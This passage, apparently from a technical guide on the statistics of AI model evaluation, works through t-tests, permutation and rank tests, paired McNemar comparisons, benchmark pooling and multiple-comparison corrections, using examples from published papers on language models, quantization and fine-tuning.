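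*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that Welch's test is the more defensible default for small independent samples, though its advantage at low run counts depends on the circumstances, and that researchers still need to look at the scores themselves whichever test they use. R uses Welch's test by default, while SciPy, the usual Python library, uses Student's unless the user sets `equal_var=False`.

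Pooling is still useful when there are many conditions and few repeats of each. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations, one of them five times and the other 15 twice. Two runs give a variance estimate with one degree of freedom, so the 5% cut-off for t is 12.7. Pooling all the repeats gives 4 + 15 = 19 degrees of freedom and lowers the cut-off to 2.09. However, pooling assumes equal variances, and the paper acknowledges that two seeds per configuration can't establish this.

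### Testing the spreads first

Many textbooks recommend first testing whether the variances differ, then using Student's test if they don't differ significantly and Welch's if they do. This first test is usually Levene's, which replaces each score with its distance from its group's mean and tests whether the average distance differs between the groups. A common variant uses the median instead of the mean.

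*Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* gives the example of a researcher comparing the response times of boys and girls. She prefers Student's test for its power, and Levene's test for equal variances gives a p-value of 0.060. Because this result is not significant, the usual rule allows her to use Student's test. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the variances are equal, just as a non-significant t-test doesn't show that two means are equal.

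Small groups make this worse. The F-test, an older test, divides one sample variance by the other. With five runs per group, it is significant at the 5% level only if one sample standard deviation is at least 3.1 times the other. If one true standard deviation is twice the other, the test misses the difference about four times in five. With ten runs per group, one sample standard deviation still has to be about twice the other for the result to be significant.

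A preliminary test also tends to miss unequal spreads when Student's test is most likely to give a false positive. In the earlier example of 20 steady runs and five erratic ones, with equal true means, an F-test at the 5% level misses the unequal spreads about one time in five, mainly when the five erratic scores happen to lie close together. In those cases, Student's standard error is at its smallest, and Student's test gives a false positive about 40% of the time. Choosing between the tests this way gives an overall false positive rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for always using Welch's test. Delacre and colleagues also advise against it.

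### One new run against several old ones

Often there is only one run of the new condition. Welch's test can't handle this, because a single score has no standard deviation. Student's test can, since with n₂ = 1 the pooled variance is simply the variance of the old runs. The difference between the new score and the old mean is significant if it exceeds

t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of old runs, s their spread, and t the cut-off for n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten old runs and a spread of 1.5 points, that is 2.26 × 1.5 × √1.1 = 3.6 points. With five old runs it is 4.6. With unlimited old runs it would still be 2.9, because the noise in the single new run remains.

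If the true difference equals the 3.6-point threshold, a single new run will differ significantly from the old runs only about half the time. With ten old runs, the true difference has to be about 5 points for 80% power.

The calculation assumes that the new condition has the same spread as the old one, and a single run can't show whether it does. If the new condition's true spread were 3 points instead of 1.5, the test would give a false positive more than a quarter of the time. Two more runs of the new condition would help far more than ten more of the old one.

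When there is only one run on each side, the spread has to come from elsewhere. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained speech-recognition models with six seeds and concluded that two single runs must differ by more than 2.77 (1.96 × √2) times the spread for the difference to be significant. For one measure of unequal performance across ethnic groups, the spread was 0.278, which gave a threshold of 0.77. But the 1.96 cut-off assumes that the spread is known. Because the spread was estimated from six runs, the cut-off should be 2.57, which raises the multiplier to 3.64 and the threshold to about 1.0. The paper does warn that its sample-size figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

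Comparisons with a rival's published score have the same structure, but people often forget that the rival's score is noisy too. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a safeguard model that detects harmful content. It trains the model with three seeds at each of three sizes, then uses a t-test to compare the three results at each size with the single published score of a competitor, GuardReasoner. At the smallest size, the improvement was 1.21 points (t = 12.6, p = 0.006).

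This test treats the competitor's score as exact, an assumption that *RealGuard* states. If GuardReasoner's scores vary between seeds as much as RealGuard's, the standard error contains √(1 + 1/3) instead of √(1/3), which doubles it, so t falls to 6.3 and p rises to 0.024. But RealGuard's spread was only about 0.17 points, and nobody has shown that GuardReasoner's is as small. If GuardReasoner's spread were 0.6 points, an improvement of 1.2 would be only about two standard errors. The test therefore supports the claim that RealGuard's recipe beats this particular GuardReasoner model more clearly than the claim that it beats GuardReasoner's recipe.

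### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

Student's and Welch's tests both assume normally distributed scores. Three or five runs are too few to check this assumption, because so few scores could come from a distribution of almost any shape. Small groups don't by themselves inflate the false positive rate. If the scores are normal with equal spreads, Student's test is exact even with two runs per group. But small groups give less protection when the scores are not normal, because the distribution of a group's mean gets closer to normal as the group grows.

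Scores from repeated evaluation runs of a fixed model can be expected to be roughly normal, because each score adds up the results on hundreds of questions. The same can't be assumed for training runs, because one bad seed can damage the answers to many questions at once, as it did in one of the three Greek fine-tunes.

Suppose five runs of a developer's old training recipe score 59, 60, 61, 62 and 63, and five runs of a new one score 64, 65, 66, 67 and 45. Four of the new runs scored higher than every old run, but the fifth collapsed. The new mean is 61.4, only 0.4 above the old one, and the new standard deviation is 9.2. Welch's t is 0.1 and the p-value is above 0.9.

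The test correctly shows that the means barely differ, but she may care about something other than the mean. If she can spot a collapsed model and train another, the typical run matters more to her, and she should report the collapse rate separately. If an automated system trains and deploys models without checking them, the mean is the right measure because it includes the collapsed runs.

The opposite error occurs when none of the runs collapses. A recipe that fails one time in three has a 30% chance of getting through three runs without a failure, and its mean then looks too high and its spread too small. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, uses a formula for events that never occur in n runs: the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability extends up to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). This upper limit is 37% for eight runs and 71% for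 three, so a few runs without a failure are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. In the simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test gave somewhat too many false positives for two-peaked scores with fewer than ten runs per group, and for skewed scores the false positive rate could reach about 10% at any group size.

Scores near 0 or 100% bunch up and become skewed because they have little room to move closer to the limit. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated data near such limits and found that bias and uncertainty generally grew as the scores got closer to them. The tests worked best after a transformation suited to the data. One option for percentages is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is about as large as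 one from 50% to 68%.

After a logit transform, however, the test compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the scores in points, and a perfect run has an infinite logit. Transforming also matters less for a large benchmark than for the individual measurements that Šimkovic and Träuble simulated. A model that averages 98% on 500 questions makes about ten mistakes per run, so its scores are only mildly skewed. On 50 questions it makes about one mistake per run, and several runs may have the same score. If all five runs of a condition have the same score, their sample variance is zero, and Welch's test treats the condition's mean as known exactly.

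Measures such as cost, running time and output length often have a long tail of high values. The guide *Analyzing lognormal data* points out that Welch's test doesn't correct for this skew. In its example, both t-tests gave p = 0.22 on the raw values. Welch's test can also have a false positive rate well above the chosen threshold on skewed data. Taking logarithms before the test usually helps.

### Permutation tests

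A permutation test avoids the bell-curve assumption by shuffling the labels, as in the comparison of the fifteen Greek models. For the developer's first experiment, with scores of 59 to 63 for the old prompt and 61 to 65 for the new one, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five. The means differ by at least the observed 2 points in 32 of them, so the p-value is 32/252, or 0.13, compared with 0.08 from the t-test.

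The number of possible divisions limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per group, the six scores can be divided in only 20 ways. Even if every new score is higher than every old score, the division with the labels swapped is just as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

| Runs per group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
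| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A permutation test of one new run against ten old ones has only 11 ways to divide the runs, so it can't give a p-value below 0.09. It takes at least 19 old runs to reach 0.05.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a related test on training seeds. It pairs the models that share a seed, takes the difference within each pair, and counts how many ways of flipping the signs of those differences give a total at least as large, in absolute value, as the observed one. With n pairs the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, so the test needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

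Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests for fewer than ten runs per group, because theirs gave far too many significant results in small groups. That warning doesn't apply to an exact test, which counts every way of dividing the runs into two groups. With two runs per group and a difference of half a standard deviation, their test gave a significant result 30% of the time. An exact test never would, because its p-value can't go below 0.33 with so few runs.

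More seriously, shuffling assumes that the two conditions have the same distribution, not merely the same mean. If the developer shuffles 20 steady scores and five erratic ones, both shuffled groups draw on the same mixture, and the result is wrong in the same direction as with pooling. She can reduce this error by calculating Welch's t for each shuffle instead of the plain difference in means.

### The Mann–Whitney test and SafeLLM4SE

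The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of one condition with every run of the other. The statistic U is the number of pairs in which the first condition scores higher, with each tie counted as half. In the developer's first experiment, the new prompt scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, ties in three and scores lower in three, so U is 20.5. If the prompts were equivalent, U would average 12.5. The exact p-value is 0.13, the same as for the permutation test.

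Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends this test as the default for independent runs in software engineering, along with Cliff's δ and a bootstrap confidence interval for the difference in means, which resamples the runs of each condition separately. Cliff's δ is the share of pairs won minus the share lost, here (19 − 3)/25 = 0.64. By the conventional labels that Ortin cites, a δ above 0.474 is large. But in small groups a δ of 0.64 can easily occur with a p-value of 0.13, so the label describes only how far the observed scores overlap, not how strong the evidence is.

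Ortin illustrates the procedure with two models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. He ran each model at least 30 times and stopped when the confidence interval for its mean was at most 1 point wide, which took 30 runs for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite and 67 for the noisier qwen2.5-coder:7b. Gemini averaged 93.35% with a standard deviation of 1.10 points, and Qwen averaged 82.38% with a standard deviation of 2.04 points. Gemini scored higher in all 2,010 pairs of runs, so δ is 1, and the bootstrap interval for the difference is 10.33 to 11.60 points.

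Welch's test, computed from the summary figures alone, gives nearly the same interval, 10.3 to 11.6. Student's standard error would be about a quarter larger, because the noisier model has more runs. The difference is so big that every test leads to the same conclusion, so we can't use this case to tell which default is better.

The choice of test can matter because Welch's test compares means, while Mann–Whitney tests, roughly, whether a run of one condition usually beats a run of the other. In the example with the collapsed run, the new recipe wins 20 of 25 pairs, which gives a Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.15. If the same pattern held in ten runs per group, with two collapses, the p-value would be about 0.02, although the means would still differ by only 0.4 points. A developer could then correctly say that the new recipe usually scores higher, but not that it scores higher on average. Ortin's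 protocol pairs a rank test with an interval for the difference in means, so it could produce a significant result alongside an interval that includes zero, which would be informative to a reader who knows why this can happen.

Mann–Whitney is a test of medians only if both distributions have the same shape and spread, though people often describe it as one without that condition. Colas and colleagues gave two conditions equal medians and found that the test rejected far too often when one was skewed and the other symmetric, and more often as the groups grew. Part of this excess reflects a real difference, because one condition may score higher than the other in more than half of all pairs even when their medians are equal. But the standard p-values also assume identical distributions, so unequal spreads can distort them even when each condition scores higher in half the pairs. In *Psychologists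 Should Use Brunner-Munzel's Instead of Mann-Whitney's U Test*, Karch recommends the Brunner–Munzel test, a rank test that allows for unequal spreads.

Welch's test, with its confidence interval, is usually the more direct way to compare average benchmark scores. A rank test makes sense if the developer decided beforehand that she cares about the typical run, or if she wants to check whether the result depends on one extreme score.

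### Whether three runs can be enough

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, propose DASA, a method that fine-tunes models on sequences of numbers that no longer correspond to readable text. They ran it three times on each of three benchmarks with two Qwen models and compared it with GRADMM, an earlier method. They caution that "three runs per setting are insufficient to establish statistical significance."

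As a general rule, this is wrong. Their published means and spreads are enough to run Welch's test:

| Model and benchmark | DASA | GRADMM | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 78.09 ± 0.16 | 77.41 ± 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 97.12 ± 0.23 | 96.29 ± 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 81.15 ± 0.29 | 80.51 ± 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 63.0 ± 0.6 | 62.2 ± 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

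The differences on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MBPP (short programming problems) are almost the same size, but only the GSM8K difference is significant, because the spread across runs is nearly three times larger on MBPP. The two remaining differences are 0.15 and 0.2 points, both with p-values above 0.5. In total, three of the six comparisons are significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

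Zhang and colleagues have a point that three runs can support only limited conclusions. The GSM8K result depends on assuming that scores are normally distributed, and an exact permutation or Mann–Whitney test on the same runs couldn't give a p-value below 0.10. A score of 97% is also close to the maximum, and three runs would often miss an occasional collapse.

With three runs per group and equal standard deviations, the observed difference has to exceed 2.78 × √(2/3), or about 2.3, standard deviations of a single run to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about three standard deviations. That is 4.5 points for a coding agent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and about 13 points for a recipe as variable as the Greek fine-tunes.

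## Comparing two conditions question by question

The t-tests in the previous section reduce each run to a single score, but each run also contains a grade for every question. If both conditions used the same questions, the developer can run a paired test by subtracting one grade from the other on each question and testing the differences. This can work with one run of each condition, because the observations are questions, not runs. The result also applies to questions of the same kind outside the benchmark.

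### What pairing removes

Wang explains the advantage with exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both models took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second model is better.

Questions that are hard for one condition are usually hard for the other, so the two scores on a question tend to be high or low together. The variance of their difference is

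Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two conditions do well on the same questions. An unpaired comparison leaves it out and so overstates the noise. The developer doesn't have to estimate it separately, because subtracting the grades takes care of it. Miller's paired standard error uses only the differences:

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

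Here dᵢ is the difference on question i, d̄ is the mean difference and n is the number of questions.

If both conditions have the same variance, the share of the variance that pairing removes equals the correlation between their scores. In Miller's example, a model's score on each question is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. These scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each model's variance is 1/12. The correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5. The unpaired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The covariance is half of 1/12, or 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, half as large. Miller gives the reduction as a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this doesn't follow from his formula. The same error affects his estimate that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. The corrected figure is about 730.

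Pairing does not cancel the random variation in individual answers, because that variation is independent between the two models. If each model in the example instead gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the unpaired variance rises to 1/2 but the covariance is still 1/24, so pairing removes only a sixth of the variance.

Real models fall between these two cases. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired variance is usually about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This is half the unpaired variance. For a developer with 500 questions and a score of 62%, the standard error of a difference is about √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 2.2 points instead of 3.1, so a 2-point gain from one run of each prompt is still less than one standard error. The standard error can be much smaller when the two conditions are very similar, because they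 disagree on fewer questions.

### The McNemar test

When every answer is simply right or wrong, a two-by-two table contains everything the comparison needs. These are the first 48 tasks from Renor's study of a memory aid for coding agents:

| | Solved without the reminder | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the reminder | 24 | 5 |
| Failed with the reminder | 1 | 18 |

The 42 tasks with the same outcome in both conditions contribute nothing to the difference, which is (5 − 1) / 48, or 8.3 percentage points. Only the other six are evidence about whether the reminder has an effect. If it has none, each of those six was equally likely to differ in either direction.

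Six tosses have 64 possible sequences. Six of them contain exactly five heads and one contains six, so the chance of at least five heads is 7/64. A split of five tails to one head would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 14/64 = 0.22. In general, if one condition wins b of the disagreements and the other wins c, with b the larger number, then

p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

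This is the exact McNemar test. Quinn McNemar's original 1947 version compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For counts of 5 and 1, it gives p = 0.10, less than half the exact value. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, and the chi-square approximation with a small correction otherwise.

As with the sign-flipping test on training seeds, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, no matter how many questions the benchmark has.

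The same counts give a standard error for the difference:

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For the 48 tasks, this is 5.0 points, compared with 10.1 if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. Renor reports an interval of −2.1 to 18.3 points, using a method by Newcombe that suits paired proportions in small samples.

Two conditions can have nearly equal totals but differ on many individual questions. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items of one type, and 8 of the same 18 in a retest. It correctly rejected four items only in the first test and three only in the retest, so its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

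### Detecting a loss of less than one point

Kübler and colleagues use the McNemar test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. The usual method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Their test is one-sided because they are looking only for losses. It calculates the chance of at least as many lost answers as they observed and leaves out equally large gains, which halves the p-value when the score has fallen. A one-sided test is fair if the developer decided beforehand that a gain wouldn't matter, as with quantization. A developer testing a new prompt usually wants to know about changes in both directions, and so needs the two-sided test.

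Variants of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, were run on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The original model scored 42.4%.

| Change | Answers lost | Answers gained | Net loss | Share of answers flipped | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 163 | 168 | −0.02 points | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8-bit floating-point model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 |
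| 8-bit weights (w8a16) | 577 | 549 | 0.11 points | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| 8-bit cache and attention (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights (w4a16) | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 points | 12.6% | under 0.00001 |

The rerun flipped 331 answers without a significant change in the score. All but three were on MATH, where 6.6% of the answers flipped, and four of the six benchmarks had none. The overall flip rate of 1.3% is therefore an average over very different benchmarks, and it is a poor guide to the rate on a developer's own benchmarks.

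FP8 and KV-FP8 flipped almost the same share of answers, but FP8's gains and losses balanced, while KV-FP8 lost 199 more answers than it gained. The share of flips, which some researchers had proposed as a sign of damage, would therefore not distinguish these two variants.

Pairing made the KV-FP8 result much clearer. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the loss of 0.79 points is 4.2 standard errors. Treating the two scores as separate samples would have given a standard error of 0.44 points, and the same loss would have been only 1.8 standard errors.

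Questions on which the models never disagree add computation but no statistical power. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, at a temperature of 0.3, and found that the answers to 5,604 never flipped between right and wrong. Removing these questions cut the test set to just over half its size but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by KV-FP8.

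A significant result doesn't show what caused the loss. A 4-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B scored 18% instead of 57%, but the drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked it with different serving software. They suspect a bug in the original software, so quantization probably didn't cause most of the drop.

### Combining several benchmarks

The table adds up all six benchmarks as if they were one. This is the first of three methods that Kübler and colleagues propose.

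- The **pooled test** adds the lost and gained answers across benchmarks and runs one McNemar test. Large benchmarks dominate it.
- The **largest-drop test** calculates (b − c) / √(b + c) for each benchmark, where b counts lost answers and c gained ones, and takes the highest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all the benchmarks to see how often the highest value would be at least that large by chance.
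- **Fisher's method** calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up −2 ln(p). If nothing has changed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

In their simulations, the pooled test had the highest detection rate when there was a small loss on every benchmark, and the largest-drop test was best when only one benchmark was affected. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

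The methods can disagree, as they do for the model with 8-bit weights, w8a16. Its total loss was 0.11 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.21. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method, however, gave 0.014 and 0.013. The separate benchmarks show why. (The p-values in the last column follow from the published counts.)

| Benchmark | Questions | Answers lost | Answers gained | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
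| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.046 |

Most of the evidence comes from 21 disagreements on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without GPQA, Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.17 and the pooled test gives about 0.34. The 21 disagreements may not all be separate observations. GPQA comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, which add up to exactly 1,192, so the benchmark apparently counts some questions two or three times.

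Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Kübler and colleagues report a loss if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. They note that this rule can produce false positives up to 15% of the time, although the rate in their simulations was lower. They applied it to 13 compressed models. If the rate is 10% per model, testing ten models with no loss would produce at least one false positive about 65% of the time. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The p-value of 0.013 for w8a16 becomes 0.04 when corrected for the three tests on that model, and 0.52 when corrected for all 39 tests on the 13 models.

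So the w8a16 result is little more than a reason to test further. Rerunning GPQA wouldn't help, since the original model gave the same answers when it was rerun there, but testing on new questions would. Kübler and colleagues tested what seems to be the same variant on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by how closely it matched the reference answers. Its average fell from 59.2% to 58.2%, with a p-value of 0.0014. That is better evidence of a small loss than the original flag, though on a different kind of score.

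The KV-FP8 result on the small model is still clearly significant after correction for 39 tests. A more prominent claim in the paper, that the tests can detect losses of 0.3 points, has weaker support. It is based on Llama-3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache, where the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Multiplying the lowest by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.075, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

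Wang suggests another way to combine benchmarks, which is to divide each difference by its standard error, add the ratios and divide the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. For w8a16 the result is about 2.0, or a one-sided p-value of 0.02, because this method gives GPQA and MuSR as much weight as MMLU-Pro. The right weighting depends on what the developer cares about, so she has to choose it before she sees the scores.

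### Averaging repeated runs

If the developer has run each condition several times, she first averages the runs for each question, to avoid false replication. Suppose she runs an old and a new prompt five times each on six questions:

| Question | Old prompt, correct out of 5 | New prompt, correct out of 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
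| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |

The mean difference is 0.167 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.151, so the standard error is 0.151 / √6 = 0.061. An unpaired comparison of the question averages would have a standard error of 0.20. The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, giving t = 2.7. With 5 degrees of freedom, the two-sided 5% cut-off is 2.57, so the result is just significant (p = 0.04).

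The sign-flipping permutation test gives a different p-value, 0.125. Four of the six differences are not zero, so there are 16 possible patterns of signs. Only two of them (all positive and all negative) give a total as far from zero as the observed one, which makes the p-value 2/16. With six questions, this result is safer because the test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed.

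With hundreds of questions, the two tests usually agree. There are too many patterns to list with that many questions, so the software draws m random ones and calculates p = (k + 1) / (m + 1), where k is the number of patterns at least as extreme as the real result. On right-or-wrong data, Kübler and colleagues found that this gave p-values within 0.001 of those from the exact McNemar test. They advise against reducing averaged scores to wins and losses, since this discards the size of each difference. In one simulation with a real drop in performance, that reduction raised the p-value from 0.007 to 0.07.

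They used the averaging method on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which answered each question 24 times. A rerun scored 0.5 points higher, with no sign of a loss (p = 0.76). Cutting the amount of text the model could handle from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the score by 7 points (p = 0.00001, the smallest value possible with 100,000 random patterns).

When questions come in related groups, the test should flip the signs of a whole group together, as *FDE-Bench* (2026) does with its 14 families of tasks.

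Repeated runs help much more here than they do for a single model's score, because pairing cancels much of the between-question variance. What remains is

SE² = ( ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K ) / n

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between the conditions across questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from the luck of single answers, and K is the number of runs. For similar models ω² is often small, so most of the remaining noise is luck, and averaging reduces it. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, with 164 questions and models that solve about half of them:

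| Method | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 2 to 4 points |

The gain is smaller at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness in the model's answers contributed more to the paired noise than variation across questions did at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

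A Welch test on the run totals leaves out ω², so it often gives a smaller p-value than the paired test on the same data. The two results are compatible because the Welch test supports a claim only about these particular questions. Because every run uses the same questions, their difficulty cancels out of the difference between the two means.

Averaging also means the developer is measuring how often a single answer is right. This can mislead her if her product takes a majority vote over many answers. Wang points out that a model right 60% of the time on every question and one right 90% of the time would both approach 100% accuracy under such a vote.

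### When there is only one fine-tuned model

A paired test treats a fine-tuned model as fixed, so it does not account for differences between training runs, such as the spread between the Greek fine-tunes of Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

A McNemar test on one training run per approach can miss large differences between runs, as *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) shows. The paper compares two approaches on two datasets, with four training seeds per approach, but runs the test only on the models from the first seed. On one dataset the p-value was 0.51, and the paper describes the first approach as matching or exceeding the second. However, three of the first approach's four training runs failed on that dataset, and the test used the one that worked. None of the second approach's runs failed. The paper reports the failures next to the p-values, but a reader who saw only the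 test would think the two approaches were equally good.

More answers from the same training runs don't show whether one training method is better than another. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one checkpoint from each run, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, which is strong evidence that one run produced better models than the other. But each method had only one training run, so the difference could have come from variation between runs rather than from the method.

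Wang also applied the paired test to models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed had no effect on accuracy, about 5% of these pairs would differ significantly at the 5% threshold. More than 5% did on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The risk of mistaking a seed effect for a difference between training recipes therefore depends on the benchmark.

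For a claim about a recipe, the developer adds the training variance to the paired variance:

SE² ≈ SE²(paired) + s_A²/S_A + s_B²/S_B

Here s_A and s_B are the spreads between training runs, and S_A and S_B are the numbers of training runs. Suppose the paired standard error is 1.2 points, the spread is 2 points for both recipes, and she trains three models per recipe. The total standard error is √(1.44 + 1.33 + 1.33) = 2.0 points. This slightly overstates the noise, because the spread between training runs already includes some of the random variation in the answers. With three models per recipe, she also needs a higher cut-off than 1.96.

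### Benchmarks with few questions

Most of the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and that it usually makes the intervals too narrow.

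The usual standard error formula fails most visibly when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions of a benchmark correctly, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If the model answers 18 correctly, the interval runs from 77% to 103%.

To measure how often the intervals miss the true accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. Resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers, so bootstrapping doesn't fix the interval in the first example.

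They call this failure "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for 100 questions, where 7.5% of the intervals miss instead of 5%. The average also includes accuracies close to 0 and 100%, where the approximation is worst. They don't claim that the approximation becomes safe above a fixed number of questions. Their better argument is that the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large benchmarks.

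For a single score they recommend the Wilson interval:

( p̂ + z²/2N ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, N is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and from 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. The other option is a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely at first and then updating with the results. For 20 out of 20 it gives almost the same range, 84% to 99.9%.

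Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions, with results that were usually positively correlated. The normal-theory and bootstrap intervals for the difference were again too narrow on small benchmarks, while intervals from a Bayesian model of the paired results contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew its accuracies and correlations from the same distributions that the method assumes. In further simulations where the method's assumptions about accuracy were wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the other two.

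Their criticism doesn't apply to the exact McNemar test, which doesn't use a normal approximation. For right-or-wrong answers, the accuracy of that approximation depends mainly on how many questions one condition gets right and the other gets wrong, so even a benchmark with thousands of questions can have too few. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their originals, and in several cases fewer than ten answers changed. In those cases it relies on the exact test rather than its bootstrap intervals.

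## Many comparisons at once: error rates and corrections

The tests so far compare two conditions at a time. A developer with several prompts will want to compare all of them, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of prompts. With k conditions, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four conditions give 6 pairs and ten give 45. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, mentions a grid of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

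Each pair compared adds another chance of a false positive. If the six tests among four conditions were independent and none of the conditions differed, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. The real chance is lower because some pairs share a condition. For normally distributed scores with equal variances, it is about 20% with four conditions and 63% with ten.

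### Two error rates

A family of comparisons is the set of tests over which the developer counts false positives together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences she declares significant, where the share is zero if she declares none.

The family-wise error rate is the right one to control for a headline claim. If a developer announces that her model beats five named competitors, one false result makes the announcement wrong. The false discovery rate suits a screen for candidates, where she will retest whatever looks promising and a false lead wastes only a few extra runs.

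Take the earlier example of a team that tries 100 changes, of which 10 help, but suppose its tests now have 80% power. These are the approximate results it can expect from independent tests:

| What the team controls | Real improvements found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each test at 5%) | 8 | 4.5 |
| False discovery rate at 20% | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| False discovery rate at 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
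| Family-wise error rate at 5% | 2.5 | under 0.1 |

Strict control of the family-wise error rate would make the team miss three quarters of the changes that help. For a screen, a false discovery rate of 20% is reasonable, provided that the team then uses new runs to test the eight or so changes that pass. Those tests form a new and much smaller family.

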